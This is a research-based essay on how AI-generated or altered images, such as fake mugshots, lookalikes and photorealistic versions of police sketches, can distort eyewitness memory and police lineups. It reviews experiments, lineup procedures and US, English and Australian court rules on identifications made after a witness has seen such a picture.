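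A lookalike or a composite can damage a witness's memory when a book of mugshots does not, plausibly because the book holds many faces, most of them nothing like the culprit, and police do not present any of them as him. A lookalike resembles the culprit, and a composite is presented as a picture of him. An enhanced or unmasked picture can be presented as the culprit and also resemble him, as Cooper and Farid's unmasked faces partly resembled the real people. The composite studies are therefore probably a better guide to the pharmacist's case than the mugshot exception, although nobody has tested this with an AI-made face.

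### When a picture makes an innocent person familiar

A different error becomes possible when the picture shows a real person. Suppose police have charged an innocent man with the pharmacy robbery, and a Facebook page turns his photograph into a fake mugshot. If the pharmacist sees the mugshot before the lineup, she may recognise his face from it and wrongly identify him as the robber. The risk is greater the more closely the mugshot resembles him.

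Deffenbacher and colleagues analysed 19 tests of transference separately. In studies where witnesses saw mugshots at about the same time as the culprit, the effect was more than twice as large as in studies where the innocent person was a bystander and no mugshots followed. A photograph seen soon after the crime is closer to the mugshot studies, where the harm was greater.

Elphick and colleagues also tested this kind of error by showing the other 136 participants a lineup in which the lookalike, now the innocent suspect, replaced the culprit. The percentages below are calculated from the group sizes and proportions they report.

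| What participants saw after the film | Picked the lookalike | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lookalike's profile | 24% | 21% | 55% |
| The culprit's profile | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| No social media site | 9% | 30% | 61% |

Elphick and colleagues found that the website made no statistically significant difference when the culprit was absent. But the figures for the lookalike rise in the worrying direction, from four out of 44 people in the last row to ten out of 42 in the first. An experiment this small could easily miss a real effect, so the result is not good evidence that innocent suspects are safe.

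Deering and colleagues tested a much larger sample of 2,051 people. Participants watched a 17-second film of a man stealing a handbag, with his face shown either from the front or in profile. After a minute of anagrams, they watched a news report announcing that police had arrested a suspect because he looked like the man on security footage. The report showed an innocent man's face for seven seconds. After another minute of anagrams, participants saw a lineup of six people in the same pose as the thief in the film. Half of the lineups included the innocent man in place of the thief.

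Among participants who had seen the thief from the front, 12% to 14% wrongly picked the man from the news. Among those who had seen the thief in profile, 49% to 50% did, while only about 3% picked any of the five fillers. Nearly a third of the people in the profile groups who wrongly picked him said they were completely certain.

Deering and colleagues' experiment had no group that skipped the news report, so it cannot show how many people would have picked the innocent man anyway. Some would have, because the researchers chose him as the filler who had looked most like the thief in earlier research. But if people had been guessing in a fair lineup, he would have attracted about one wrong choice in six, and in the profile groups he attracted more than nine in ten. Witnesses who got a poor view of the culprit seem to be most at risk.

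The experiment grew out of the serial killer Ted Bundy's 1984 appeal. Bundy argued that a witness had identified him only because she had seen his picture in a newspaper. The prosecution replied that the newspaper showed him from the front, whereas she had seen the culprit in profile, and the court dismissed the appeal. Deering and colleagues found that participants picked the innocent man about equally often whichever way his news photograph faced. AI image generators can show a face from any angle, but this result suggests that an image could mislead a witness without matching the angle from which the witness saw the culprit.

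If the accused is guilty, seeing a picture of him may make a witness more accurate. Kleider-Offutt, Stevens and Capodanno (2021), in *He did it! Or did I just see him on Twitter?*, showed participants films of crimes and then Twitter photographs of either the culprit or an innocent person. People who had seen the culprit's photograph were more likely to identify him and more confident about it. The picture can still undermine the lineup, which is supposed to test whether the witness remembers the culprit from the crime, because a witness who has studied his photograph could identify him without remembering the crime at all.

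### What researchers have tested on AI-made images

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) used AI-made images. Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist who pioneered the study of false memories, was one of the researchers. They showed 200 people in the United States 24 pictures, including holiday views, news photographs and archive images, and then had them play Pac-Man for two minutes. Four groups of 50 then each saw a different second set of pictures and answered a question about each original.

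Twelve of the 24 pictures were the same for everyone apart from any animation, and served as a check. The researchers could edit the other 12. Changes included a woman's expression, a runner's ethnicity, the time of day and the presence of a military vehicle. The last column shows how many questions about these 12 pictures participants answered wrongly, which the researchers counted as false memories.

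| What the group saw second | False memories |
|---|---|
| The original pictures again | 18.9% |
| AI videos made from the original pictures | 23.7% |
| AI-edited pictures | 31.4% |
| AI videos made from the edited pictures | 38.7% |

Videos made from edited pictures produced 2.05 times as many false memories as the original pictures. People were also more confident in these false memories, rating their confidence at 5.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.5 for the control group's errors. For edits to people, the rate of false memories was 19% in the control group, 42% with edited pictures and 45% with videos of them.

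This experiment tested memory for scenes and details, not recognition of a culprit's face, and it involved no crime or lineup. Participants answered the final questions only minutes after seeing the altered pictures. The results may apply most directly to false depictions, because one question was whether participants remembered a bride smiling in the original photograph. Someone who watched Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest and later saw the White House's altered picture could plausibly come to remember her crying, but this is an inference from an experiment that used photographs of strangers, not a real event.

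A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which witnesses saw an AI likeness of a suspect and then took a lineup test. The nearest paper, *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), covers lineups that include a face recognition system's top match when that match is the wrong person. It concerns how an innocent person gets into a lineup, not what the witness saw beforehand.

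### The argument that synthetic likenesses contaminate memory

Without a direct experiment, the case against these images depends on a chain of four premises.

1. Some witnesses see a synthetic likeness of the suspect before police test their memory.
2. They take the face in it for the culprit's.
3. Seeing it changes their memory of the culprit.
4. The change lasts until the test.

If all four hold for a witness, that witness may miss a guilty person or identify an innocent one. The commitment effect can lead to the same mistake more directly, because a witness who has said that the face is the culprit's may stick to that claim even if their memory is intact.

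Witnesses plausibly see such images, but it is hard to say how many do. Elphick and colleagues cite court cases from the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia in which a witness identified someone from a social media picture. Vredeveldt and Tredoux (2022) warn that a composite that police publish could influence other witnesses in the same case. But the social media cases involved genuine photographs, and nobody seems to have counted the witnesses who have seen a synthetic likeness. The experiments don't show how often this happens, because the researchers made sure that participants saw the picture. Viral images may also be more common in cases where police have good footage or other strong evidence and need witnesses less.

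It is more debatable whether witnesses believe the face is the culprit's, because they can compare the picture with what they saw. Sporer and colleagues suggest that a witness may ignore a composite if the nose is too small or the face too thin. People can also be wary of what they read online. In an older study reported by the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, people formed fewer false memories from Twitter than one might expect, and one of the researchers, Susan Ravizza, credited them with "well-deserved skepticism".

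Witnesses may not reliably reject a bad likeness. In a 1985 experiment by Jenkins and Davies, which Sporer and colleagues review, people watched a film of a shoplifter and then saw a composite. Some composites had obvious errors, such as the wrong hair or a moustache the shoplifter didn't have. Of the people who saw these, 41% chose a lineup member with the false feature and only 12% chose the culprit. In the other groups, 40% chose the culprit and nobody chose a lineup member with the false feature.

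Suspicion about an image's origin may not protect a witness's memory much. Pataranutaporn and colleagues told participants that the second set of pictures had been through a filter and labelled them as enhanced, but the altered versions still produced more false memories. Participants who distrusted the media and official institutions were not significantly less susceptible. Because every group saw the label, the experiment cannot show how many more false memories participants would have formed without it.

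It is hard to prove that the image changes a witness's memory, because researchers see only her decision at a lineup and must infer the memory behind it. A witness who sees a composite unlike the man she remembers may doubt herself and become reluctant to choose anyone. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, half of those who had seen a composite picked nobody, compared with a tenth of the control group. That could be caution with no loss of memory, and the researchers could not tell which it was because every lineup contained the culprit.

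Elphick and colleagues' results suggest that caution is not the whole explanation. If the lookalike had only made people hesitant, they should also have picked nobody more often when the culprit was absent, but they did so slightly less often than the control group. Kleider-Offutt and colleagues have more direct evidence, since they asked participants whether they remembered the person they had picked from the film or from Twitter. Remembering the culprit from the crime was associated with correct identifications, while remembering someone from Twitter led only to mistakes. They concluded that seeing innocent people on social media makes it harder for witnesses to remember where they saw a face.

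Describing the culprit early might help protect a witness's memory, but it may not be enough. In another experiment from 1985, a misleading composite did much less harm when participants had first answered questions about the culprit's features. Real witnesses often describe the culprit to police on the day of the crime, but the participants of Elphick and colleagues and of Deering and colleagues gave no such description before seeing the innocent man. Wells and colleagues' participants did describe the face before they saw a composite, and their accuracy still fell by 40 points.

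Sporer and colleagues concluded that the harm from composites seems to be short-lived, and possibly limited to cases where the witness sees the composite shortly before the lineup. If so, a pharmacist who saw a false portrait the day after the robbery might be little affected by it at a lineup weeks later.

Two experiments do not fit that conclusion well. Wells and colleagues showed the composite almost immediately after the face and still found a large effect two days later, and the lookalike in Elphick and colleagues' study impaired memory across a full week. Elphick and colleagues also cite research in which false information had more effect when people received it two weeks after the event rather than 20 minutes after, presumably because the original memory had faded. Police may hold a lineup months after a crime, and none of these experiments lasted that long.

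Most of the studies also showed the picture only once. A viral image can reappear whenever a newspaper covers the case. Sporer and colleagues urge researchers to study repeated viewing because witnesses may look at published pictures again to refresh their memories before a lineup. The pharmacist may do this conscientiously, believing the portrait shows the man who robbed her.

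## What circulated images do to a police lineup, and how courts respond

A lineup is informative only if the witness's choice comes from memory of the crime. Police can limit other influences through the faces they include, the instructions they give and the officer they put in the room, but they cannot control what the witness has already seen on a phone.

### What makes a lineup informative

A sound lineup has well-matched fillers and is run by an officer who does not know who the suspect is. John Wixted, a psychologist at UC San Diego, adds in the university's *How Eyewitness Memory Can Serve Justice* that police should also include only one suspect, tell the witness that the culprit may be absent, and record how confident the witness is in any identification. In *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data*, Menne, Winter and colleagues (2023) call a lineup fair when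 only memory of the culprit could distinguish the suspect from the fillers.

Wixted, Wells and colleagues (2021) add in *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* that police should never test a witness on the same suspect twice, because a lineup changes the witness's memory. In the pharmacy example, the pharmacist compares each photograph with her memory of the robber and picks the best match if it is good enough. But studying the photographs also stores those faces in her memory. If police show her one of the same men a month later, she may mistake him for the robber, an error called unconscious transference. She will probably be more confident too, even if he is innocent and she rejected him the first time.

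The paper grew out of the case of Charles Don Flores, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *One and Done*. In January 1998 a woman in a Dallas suburb saw two men enter the house of a neighbour, who was later found shot dead. She told police that one was a white man with shoulder-length hair. Police suspected Flores, a Hispanic man with a crew cut, but she picked nobody from a photo lineup that included him. At his trial the next year she confidently identified him, and the jury convicted him. He was still on death row when the paper appeared. Wixted argues that her failure to pick Flores from the lineup was evidence of his innocence.

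Such reversals seem to be common in wrongful convictions. A 2011 study of 250 DNA exonerations found 161 in which an eyewitness had confidently misidentified the accused in court. In 92 of those cases, information about the witness's initial confidence survived, and none of those witnesses had been confident at first, according to BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted*. In an analysis of more than 900 exonerations published in 2025, Wixted's team found reports of the first identification for 208 cases. In 18 of them, the witness had confidently picked the innocent person. In the other 190, the witness had picked a filler, said the suspect was not there, or identified him only hesitantly.

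The first test therefore often contained a warning. But the figures cannot show how often a confident first identification is right, because the witness was wrong in every case in the sample. Cases with surviving records may also be unusual, since defence lawyers have good reason to preserve a hesitant first answer. Elizabeth Loftus, a co-author of the 2021 paper, thinks Wixted overstates the accuracy of memory. In a recent survey, though, 90% of memory experts agreed with a narrower claim, that a witness's confidence can indicate accuracy if police run the lineup properly and record the confidence immediately.

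### How a viral picture gets round the safeguards

Suppose the pharmacy suspect whose fake mugshot is on Facebook goes into a lineup with five fillers who fit the pharmacist's description as well as he does. Someone who knows nothing about the case could not tell which man is the suspect. The pharmacist could, if she has seen the mugshot, because his would be the only familiar face.

Police have also compromised lineups by showing witnesses a suspect's photo beforehand. *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* describes a New York case in which a witness looked through mugshots and identified the 31st, a photo of St. Clair Steward. Detectives later put Steward in a lineup, and the witness picked him again. He spent two months in jail before DNA evidence cleared him.

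Having the lineup run by an officer who does not know which person is the suspect does not solve the problem either. It keeps the officer from revealing whom police suspect, but the witness has already read that in the mugshot's caption.

A circulated picture can also act as a witness's first identification test. Police sometimes show a witness a single person and ask whether he is the culprit, a procedure called a showup. Like a showup, a captioned mugshot in a friend's message presents one person without fillers, but it comes with no warning that he may be innocent and no record of the witness's reaction. A later lineup is then her second test, although the police file will list it as her first.

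This applies only if the picture shows the suspect or someone who looks very much like him. If a chatbot invented the face and it looks nothing like the suspect, the lineup is still the first test of whether the pharmacist recognises him. The main danger is then that she fails to recognise a guilty suspect.

Wixted's case for trusting a confident witness applies to uncontaminated memories. If the mugshot keeps appearing in the pharmacist's feed, she may arrive at the lineup already sure of the suspect's face. The officer will correctly record her confidence, but a jury could not tell from that record how much of it came from the robbery rather than the mugshot.

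### Whether police could match the fillers to the picture

If the suspect stands out because he looks familiar from a circulated picture, police could choose fillers who also resemble the picture. This makes sense only when the suspect himself resembles it.

In *Suspect-filler similarity* (2026), participants saw a culprit with a distinctive feature and then a lineup in which the fillers had either an exact copy of the feature or a similar one. In the first experiment, with 4,915 participants, the innocent suspect's feature fitted the description of the culprit's. Participants identified the culprit more often when the fillers had similar features than when they had exact copies, and identified the innocent suspect no more often. In the second experiment, with 1,964 participants, the innocent suspect's feature was identical to the culprit's, and exact copies worked better.

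If police arrest a man because he looks like a viral portrait, he will share its features whether or not he is the robber, and the pharmacist may now believe that the robber had them. His position is closer to that of the innocent suspect in the second experiment, so close copying seems safer for him. This is an inference, since neither experiment involved a picture that circulated between the crime and the lineup.

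If the suspect does not resemble the portrait, matching the fillers to it would be a mistake. The pharmacist would see five men who look like the portrait and one who doesn't, and would probably rule him out, even if he is guilty. Police would do better to match the fillers to the description she gave before she saw the portrait, if she gave one.

AI makes fillers easier to produce, and one experiment suggests that AI-generated fillers can be fair. Bell, Menne and colleagues (2024), in *On the advantages of using AI-generated images of filler faces*, showed 766 people a staged video of four men in Bayern Munich fan clothing beating a Borussia Dortmund supporter. Each participant then saw four lineups. The fillers were either photographs from a database or faces generated by Adobe Photoshop from written descriptions of the culprits. In simultaneous lineups, participants picked the innocent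 suspect 5% of the time when the fillers were synthetic and 10% of the time when they were photographs. In sequential lineups, the figures were 10% and 14%. Using a statistical model, the researchers found no sign that the suspect stood out among the synthetic faces. Participants detected the culprit about equally well with either kind of filler.

The conditions favoured the synthetic faces. The researchers cropped every face, put it on a black background and displayed it at 142 by 214 pixels, which would hide many of the flaws that give an AI image away. They also discarded images with obvious faults. East Texas A&M University's *Can AI Make Police Lineups Fairer?* describes a project in which the psychologist Curt Carlson is using eye-tracking and large online studies to test whether a real suspect's photograph stands out among five AI faces. Heather Flowe of the University of Birmingham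 told BBC Science Focus that people can still often tell real faces from AI ones. She also said AI faces may look more trustworthy, because image generators are trained mostly on pictures of people who were happy to be photographed. A suspect who looks tired in his custody photograph could therefore seem guilty by comparison.

Bell and colleagues generated their lineup fillers from text descriptions. An officer who instead gave a generator the viral portrait and asked for five similar faces might get five versions of the same man. Bell and colleagues point out that when all the faces in a lineup look almost identical, the witness has hardly any features to recognise the culprit by.

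### How much an identification is worth after exposure

The experiment by Elphick and colleagues, in which some participants saw a lookalike's social media profile before the lineup, allows a rough calculation of how far a misleading picture can weaken an identification. The chance that an identified suspect is the culprit is

gc / (gc + (1 − g)f)

Here g is the share of lineups in which the suspect is the culprit, c is how often witnesses pick a guilty suspect, and f is how often they pick an innocent one.

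Among participants who had not seen the social media site, 45.3% picked the culprit when he was in the lineup, and 38.6% picked somebody when he was not. If those wrong choices were spread evenly across six faces, 6.4% of witnesses would pick an innocent suspect. At these rates, 1,000 lineups with a guilty suspect and 1,000 with an innocent one would lead to 453 identifications of guilty suspects and 64 of innocent ones, so an identified suspect would be the culprit 88% of the time.

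Only 11.1% of witnesses who had seen the lookalike's profile picked the culprit. If witnesses still pick an innocent suspect 6.4% of the time, then in 1,000 lineups with a guilty suspect and 1,000 with an innocent one, they identify 111 guilty suspects and 64 innocent ones. The share of identified suspects who are guilty falls to 63%. The chance that an identified suspect is innocent roughly triples because witnesses recognise fewer guilty suspects while picking the same number of innocent ones.

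The result assumes even odds before the lineup, an even spread of wrong choices, and no rise in wrong choices after exposure. The even odds may be generous. Wixted and Mickes report in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* that a 2016 field study with the Houston police estimated that 65% of lineups contained an innocent suspect. Nobody can check that estimate directly because the truth about real suspects is usually unknown.

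The assumption that wrong choices do not rise is doubtful when the innocent suspect is the person in the picture. Of participants who had not seen the site, 9% chose the lookalike, compared with 24% of those who had seen his profile. The table shows how the answer changes when these rates replace the even spread, and when only 35% of suspects are guilty.

| Share of suspects who are guilty | Innocent suspect | Chance an identified suspect is the culprit, no exposure | Same chance, after seeing the lookalike |
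|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Any lineup member | 88% | 63% |
| 35% | Any lineup member | 79% | 48% |
| 50% | The lookalike | 83% | 32% |
| 35% | The lookalike | 73% | 20% |

The lower two rows rest on a difference that was not statistically significant, so they are more a warning than an estimate. But they describe a plausible sequence in which a picture leads the public to a man who resembles it, police arrest him, and a witness who has seen the picture views the lineup.

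Based on the same data, if a suspect starts with a 50% chance of being guilty, a rejection by a participant who had not seen the site lowers that chance to 36%. Participants who had seen the lookalike's profile rejected the lineup about equally often whether or not the culprit was in it, so their rejections gave little or no information about guilt. Wixted's argument that an early rejection points to innocence would not hold for witnesses like these.

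### American courts and suggestion by private people

In *Manson v. Brathwaite* (1977), the US Supreme Court allowed evidence from an undercover officer who had identified a heroin seller from a single photograph that a colleague left for him. Under the constitutional test the Court set out, a judge first decides whether police used an unnecessarily suggestive procedure. If they did, the judge decides whether the identification is reliable anyway, considering how well the witness saw the culprit, the witness's attention and certainty, the accuracy of the witness's earlier description, and the time between the crime and the identification.

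Under the test, a witness's certainty counts in favour of the identification, even though the suggestion may have caused that certainty. A viral picture makes this weakness worse because a witness can see it dozens of times.

*Perry v. New Hampshire* (2012) restricted the test to suggestion that police arrange. A woman had told an officer that the man she saw breaking into cars was standing in the car park beside another officer. Police had not arranged the encounter to obtain an identification. The Supreme Court held that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, did not require a judge to screen her evidence for reliability. The majority relied instead on cross-examination, defence lawyers, jury instructions, and the rules that let judges exclude evidence when its risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting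 alone, argued that suggestion endangers the accuracy of a trial whether or not police intended it.

New Jersey had already taken a different approach in *State v. Chen* (2011). A stranger had attacked a woman in her home. Her husband suspected his former girlfriend, found photographs of her online and showed them to his wife, who later picked the former girlfriend from a police photo lineup. The state's Supreme Court held that a judge must hold a hearing, if the defence asks for one, when there is evidence that an identification took place in highly suggestive circumstances, even if police had nothing to do with them. In *State v. Henderson*, decided the same day, the court set a lower threshold for a hearing when the suggestion comes from police. Because *Chen* rests on state evidence law, *Perry* did not overturn it.

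Without a hearing, the jury has to judge the identification for itself, but research reviewed in *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context* suggests that ordinary people tend to trust identifications too much. In 2012, New Jersey tried to help jurors by introducing a long instruction about how memory works and how lineups go wrong.

Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested New Jersey's jury instruction on eyewitness evidence with 335 mock jurors who watched a video of a murder trial. Half saw a weak identification, made from five photographs with an officer who knew who the suspect was and never asked the witness about media coverage. The others saw a strong one. With a standard instruction, 23% convicted on the weak identification and 26% on the strong one. With the New Jersey instruction,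 the figures fell to 9% and 12%. The instruction made jurors more sceptical without helping them to tell good evidence from bad. The two identifications differed in ten ways, so the study does not show how jurors would respond to one whose only flaw was that the witness had seen a viral image.

### Social media identifications in other courts

Elphick and colleagues list cases in which a witness saw someone on social media before or after a police lineup. In *State of Oregon v. Soza* (2008), a witness failed to identify Soza in a lineup, police then showed the witness a MySpace picture of him, and his conviction survived an appeal. *Soza* is a poor guide to current Oregon law because the state's Supreme Court adopted a stricter approach in *State v. Lawson* (2012), which requires prosecutors to show that an identification rests on what the witness saw.

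In *R v McCullough* (2011), the English Court of Appeal considered a lineup identification unreliable because the witness had already found the man on Facebook. In *R v Alexander and McGill* (2012), it criticised police for not disclosing the details of a Facebook identification that came before the lineup. The convictions stood in both cases. In *R v Phillips* (2020), other people had shown three witnesses to a stabbing a social media picture of the accused. The court stressed that jurors should consider whether the witnesses were recognising the attacker or only the man in the picture.

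An Australian court went further in *R v Benfield* (2015) and refused to admit a formal identification that followed a Facebook search. All these cases involved genuine photographs, so they show how courts treat a formal identification made after a witness has seen a suspect's picture, but not how courts would treat one made after a witness has seen an AI-generated face.

In England and Wales, Code D, the code of practice on identification under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, covers images that the public sees through the media or social networking sites "for the purpose of identifying and tracing suspects". Under the 2017 version, police must keep a copy of material they release, normally let the suspect or a lawyer view it before any lineup, and ask each witness after the lineup whether they have seen published images or descriptions. Officers must record the answer and the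 circumstances.

### The same rules applied to an AI image

None of these rules mentions AI. Their effect depends largely on who posted the picture.

| Rule | A stranger posts the AI image | Police post the AI image |
|---|---|---|
| US due process (*Manson* and *Perry*) | No screening by a judge | Screening only if the court treats the post as part of an identification procedure |
| New Jersey (*Henderson* and *Chen*) | A hearing if the defence shows highly suggestive circumstances | A hearing on a lower showing of suggestion |
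| England and Wales (Code D and the judge's general powers) | Code D fits poorly, but a judge can exclude unfair evidence or warn the jury | Police must keep the image, disclose it and ask witnesses about it |

If a Facebook page posts a fake mugshot of the accused to attract clicks, a witness who saw it could, under *Perry*, identify him in court without any special hearing. The defence would have to expose the problem through cross-examination, which is difficult if the witness sincerely believes she remembers him from the crime. In New Jersey, a picture of the accused in a prison jumpsuit, captioned as the robber, would be a strong candidate for "highly suggestive", but the defence would still need evidence that the witness had seen it.

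The *Manson* test is harder to apply to a police post, such as the Utah sheriff's enhanced picture of the Kirk suspect. Prosecutors could argue that police were asking the public for a name, not arranging an identification by a particular witness. The defence could answer that police chose the picture, knew witnesses would see it, and had no need to alter the original photograph. A judge who agreed with the defence could still let the jury hear the identification after finding it reliable.

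Code D deals more directly with police releases, though it predates the use of chatbots to sharpen photographs. A copy of the published picture does little to show a defence lawyer what the software invented. Police would also need to keep the original photograph, the name of the program and the instructions they gave it.

The rules also miss the harm an inaccurate portrait may do by preventing an identification. If the pharmacist rejects a lineup that contains the real robber because he does not look like the portrait, there is no identification for a judge to exclude. The defence will present her answer as evidence of innocence, and prosecutors would need a record of which images she had seen to explain why it might not be.

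### What police can do before and during the lineup

At the first interview, police can take a full description and ask an open question, such as what the witness has seen or heard about the crime since it happened. Showing the witness the viral image to ask whether she recognises it would expose her to it again. In the experiment by Papailiou and colleagues, the strong identification came from a witness whom the officer had both asked about media exposure and told to avoid coverage of the crime. This advice will not keep every witness off social media, but it may stop some from searching for the culprit.

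Code D requires officers to ask witnesses after the lineup which pictures they have seen. Asking early as well would let officers choose fillers with those pictures in mind and start with witnesses who have not seen them. Asking again afterwards would catch anything a witness saw in between.

A court needs more than a witness's "yes" when she is asked whether she saw a circulated image. The record should include a copy of the image and state where and roughly how often she saw it, what the caption said, and whether she told anyone that it showed the culprit. Posts can disappear, so officers should save the image the same day. They should also note whether it is genuine, altered or fully synthetic, since a lawyer will need to know whether it shows the suspect's real face.

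The same record should include how confident the witness is, in her own words and before anyone comments on her choice. BBC Science Focus reports that in 2014 a US National Academies panel recommended recording confidence, but that many American forces still do not, and that Britain has no such recommendation. Indiana passed its first law on eyewitness identification procedures only in 2025, according to the Innocence Project's *The Breakthrough Policy Wins We Secured That Shaped 2025*.

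Testing a witness early gives a picture less time to spread and the witness fewer chances to see it, but police cannot always hold a lineup before a picture circulates. Strangers had made AI versions of the Kirk suspect's picture within hours of the FBI's release, before police had anyone to put in a lineup. Police also should not arrest someone on thin evidence just to hold a lineup sooner, because that would add innocent suspects, and the calculation above shows how quickly they reduce the value of an identification.

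## Photorealistic images made from police sketches

When police have no suspect to put in a lineup and no clear photograph of the culprit, they may ask a witness to help them make a composite sketch. In 2025 police in Goodyear, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona, began turning such sketches into images that look like photographs.

### How Goodyear makes its pictures

Officer Mike Bonasera has drawn the department's composites for about five years, up to seven in a typical year, according to Gizmodo. In early 2025, while trying out a new version of ChatGPT, he gave it one of his drawings. The result "made my jaw drop", he said in KJZZ's *Goodyear is one of the first police departments to use AI* (2025). He then tried sketches from old cases in which police had already made an arrest. The police chief and the county attorney were also impressed, according to Police1's *Ariz. PD uses AI to enhance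 suspect sketches* (2025), and the department began using the method in open cases.

Bonasera still interviews the witness and draws the face by hand, then uses ChatGPT to make the drawing lifelike. Clark reported in *Goodyear PD uses AI for suspect sketches* that Bonasera gives ChatGPT the witness's corrections, such as making the man older or his chin a little wider, until the witness says "that's the guy". The work now takes minutes instead of hours.

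The department had published two of these pictures by December 2025. In April it was looking for a man who had grabbed a young woman before she got away and ran home. The picture shows a man with a moustache, a hoodie and glasses pushed up on his forehead. The second followed a shooting in late November and shows a man in a beanie who looks surprised, because the witness kept mentioning the suspect's surprise. Both carried a notice that the image was AI-generated and "does not depict a real person". The notice is accurate in that neither face belongs to a particular person, but the department published the pictures so that somebody would recognise a real suspect.

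The April picture brought a "deluge of tips", Bonasera said in *Ariz. Police Department Using Artificial Intelligence-Generated Images to Help Catch Suspects* (2025). By December neither picture had led to an arrest, according to Phoenix New Times' *Goodyear police are using AI for suspect sketches. Experts have doubts*. A search of 2026 news coverage found no arrest since then, no third picture and no other department that had adopted the method.

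Xiang (2023), in *Developers Created AI to Generate Police Sketches. Experts Are Horrified*, described a program that two developers built with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 at a hackathon in December 2022. The developers wanted to save the two to three hours they estimated a police drawing takes. They had not released the program at the time of the article.

### What the software has to work with

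A Goodyear sergeant told Phoenix New Times that AI "just sharpens the final product". That description fits photo enhancement, where the original image rules out at least some faces, but a composite is based on memory, so no photograph limits what the software can add.

The only checks on the photorealistic image's accuracy are the sketch and the witness's approval, and both depend on the same memory. If the witness remembers the chin as wider than it was, the sketch and the image will probably both show it too wide, and the witness will probably still approve.

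Bonasera says that seeing a lifelike face helps witnesses describe the culprit more precisely, and he may be right. According to *Facial Composite Production by Eyewitnesses*, a 2007 review, composite systems produce poor likenesses even of familiar faces, possibly because people remember a face as a whole but have to build the composite one feature at a time. Newer programs show the witness many complete faces at once and generate new ones from those the witness picks.

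In Goodyear, though, the witness reacts to one face that ChatGPT generated. Details the witness never mentioned, such as eyebrow thickness or the lines around the eyes, stay in the picture unless the witness objects.

The department's tests do not establish how well the method works. Bonasera knew what the arrested people looked like when he judged the results, and an arrest may be more likely when the original sketch is unusually good. The news reports give no figures. Clark's television demonstration started from a drawing of her by elementary school art students, but the people adjusting the picture knew her face.

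### Why a lifelike face looks more certain than it is

A pencil line for a jaw fits a range of jaws, and people familiar with drawings allow for that. A photorealistic image shows a specific jaw width, skin shade and approximate age, even if the witness was unsure of them. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, told Phoenix New Times that "one good thing about a sketch is it's sketchy", because a witness may not be able to remember a stranger more precisely than that. Bonasera has acknowledged the concern that the public may think police know more about the man's appearance than they do.

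False precision can cause police to miss a correct tip, as the former police chief Jim Bueermann feared in the Kirk case. A person whose neighbour closely matches the picture also has a stronger reason to call the police than they would with a drawing. Nathan Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union worries less about wildly wrong faces, which people would notice, than about several small errors that add up.

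The day before the Goodyear department published its first picture, which showed a moustached man in a kidnapping appeal, it had posted AI-generated action figures of its officers. The man notably resembled the figure of Bonasera. Since AI made both pictures, the likeness may come from the way image generators tend to depict a white man with a thick brown moustache. If so, the picture would also resemble many other men with moustaches, who could be mistaken for the suspect.

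### Whether making a composite harms the witness's memory

In the 2005 experiment by Wells, Charman and Olson, seeing someone else's composite made people worse at picking out a face. Other participants built a composite themselves with a computer program. Only 10% of them chose the right face from the lineup, and 58% picked nobody.

*Does constructing a facial composite affect eyewitness memory?* (Tredoux, Sporer and colleagues, 2021) combined 23 studies with 2,276 participants and found no significant harm from building a composite. The table shows how often participants identified the right person when that person was in the lineup.

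| Study | Built a composite | Did not build one |
|---|---|---|
| Wells and colleagues (2005), first experiment | 10% | 84% |
| Wells and colleagues (2005), second experiment | 18% | 60% |
| Maskow and colleagues (2007), close repeat of the first | 98% | 100% |
| McClure and Shaw (2002), second experiment, faces drawn by hand | 78% | 66% |
| Average of all 23 studies | 62% | 66% |

The conclusion depends partly on whether the two Wells experiments are included. With them, the odds of a correct identification were a third lower for builders, but the margin of error ran from 59% lower to 11% higher. Without them, the odds were practically equal, with a margin from 27% lower to 40% higher. Tredoux and colleagues favour leaving them out as outliers. They point out that Wells and colleagues used the same photograph at the start and in the lineup, which makes the test easier. That might explain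 the 84% but not the 10%, and Tredoux and colleagues admit they cannot explain the difference. The scores in the repeat by Maskow and colleagues were so high that they could hide a small harm, but not a collapse.

When the culprit was absent, 29% of participants who had built a composite and 30% of the others wrongly picked someone, which was also not a significant difference.

This is fairly reassuring about ordinary composites but much less so about Goodyear's. Tredoux and colleagues attribute the lack of harm partly to the fact that most composites do not look like real faces, so a witness can tell the memory of the composite from the memory of the culprit. ChatGPT removes that difference by making the composite look real. A witness who has said "that's the guy" to a lifelike face may also feel committed to it.

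The studies differ from police work in other ways. Participants typically built the composite eight minutes after seeing the face, whereas in police work the delay is usually at least a day or two. Only two of the studies used drawings, which participants made themselves without a police artist. Those participants did slightly better than people who drew nothing. Kuivaniemi-Smith's *Understanding and Improving the Effectiveness of Sketch Facial Composites* (2023) calls artists' sketches one of the oldest and least researched composite methods, so even the effect of the hand-drawn stage is uncertain.

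The closest comparison is between two generations of composite software. Pike, Brace and colleagues (2019), in *Advances in Facial Composite Technology, Utilizing Holistic Construction*, found that newer programs, which work with whole faces, led to no more misidentifications than older ones, which assemble separate features. That is mildly encouraging, but none of the 23 studies on building composites, or the ten on viewing them, compared a drawing with a photorealistic version of it.

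### Other witnesses who see the picture

Publication also shows the picture to other witnesses, and the evidence of harm is stronger for them. In two 1994 experiments by Franzen and Sporer, reviewed by Sporer and colleagues, some lineups left out the culprit and included an innocent man who resembled a misleading composite. In one experiment, 40% of the people who had seen that composite picked him, compared with 12% of those who had seen an accurate composite or none. In the other, which used fillers who looked more alike, the figures were 16% and 2%.

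Seeing a composite may also make a witness's confidence less informative. In the first Wells experiment, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.59 for people who had seen no composite and 0.12 for people who had seen one made by someone else.

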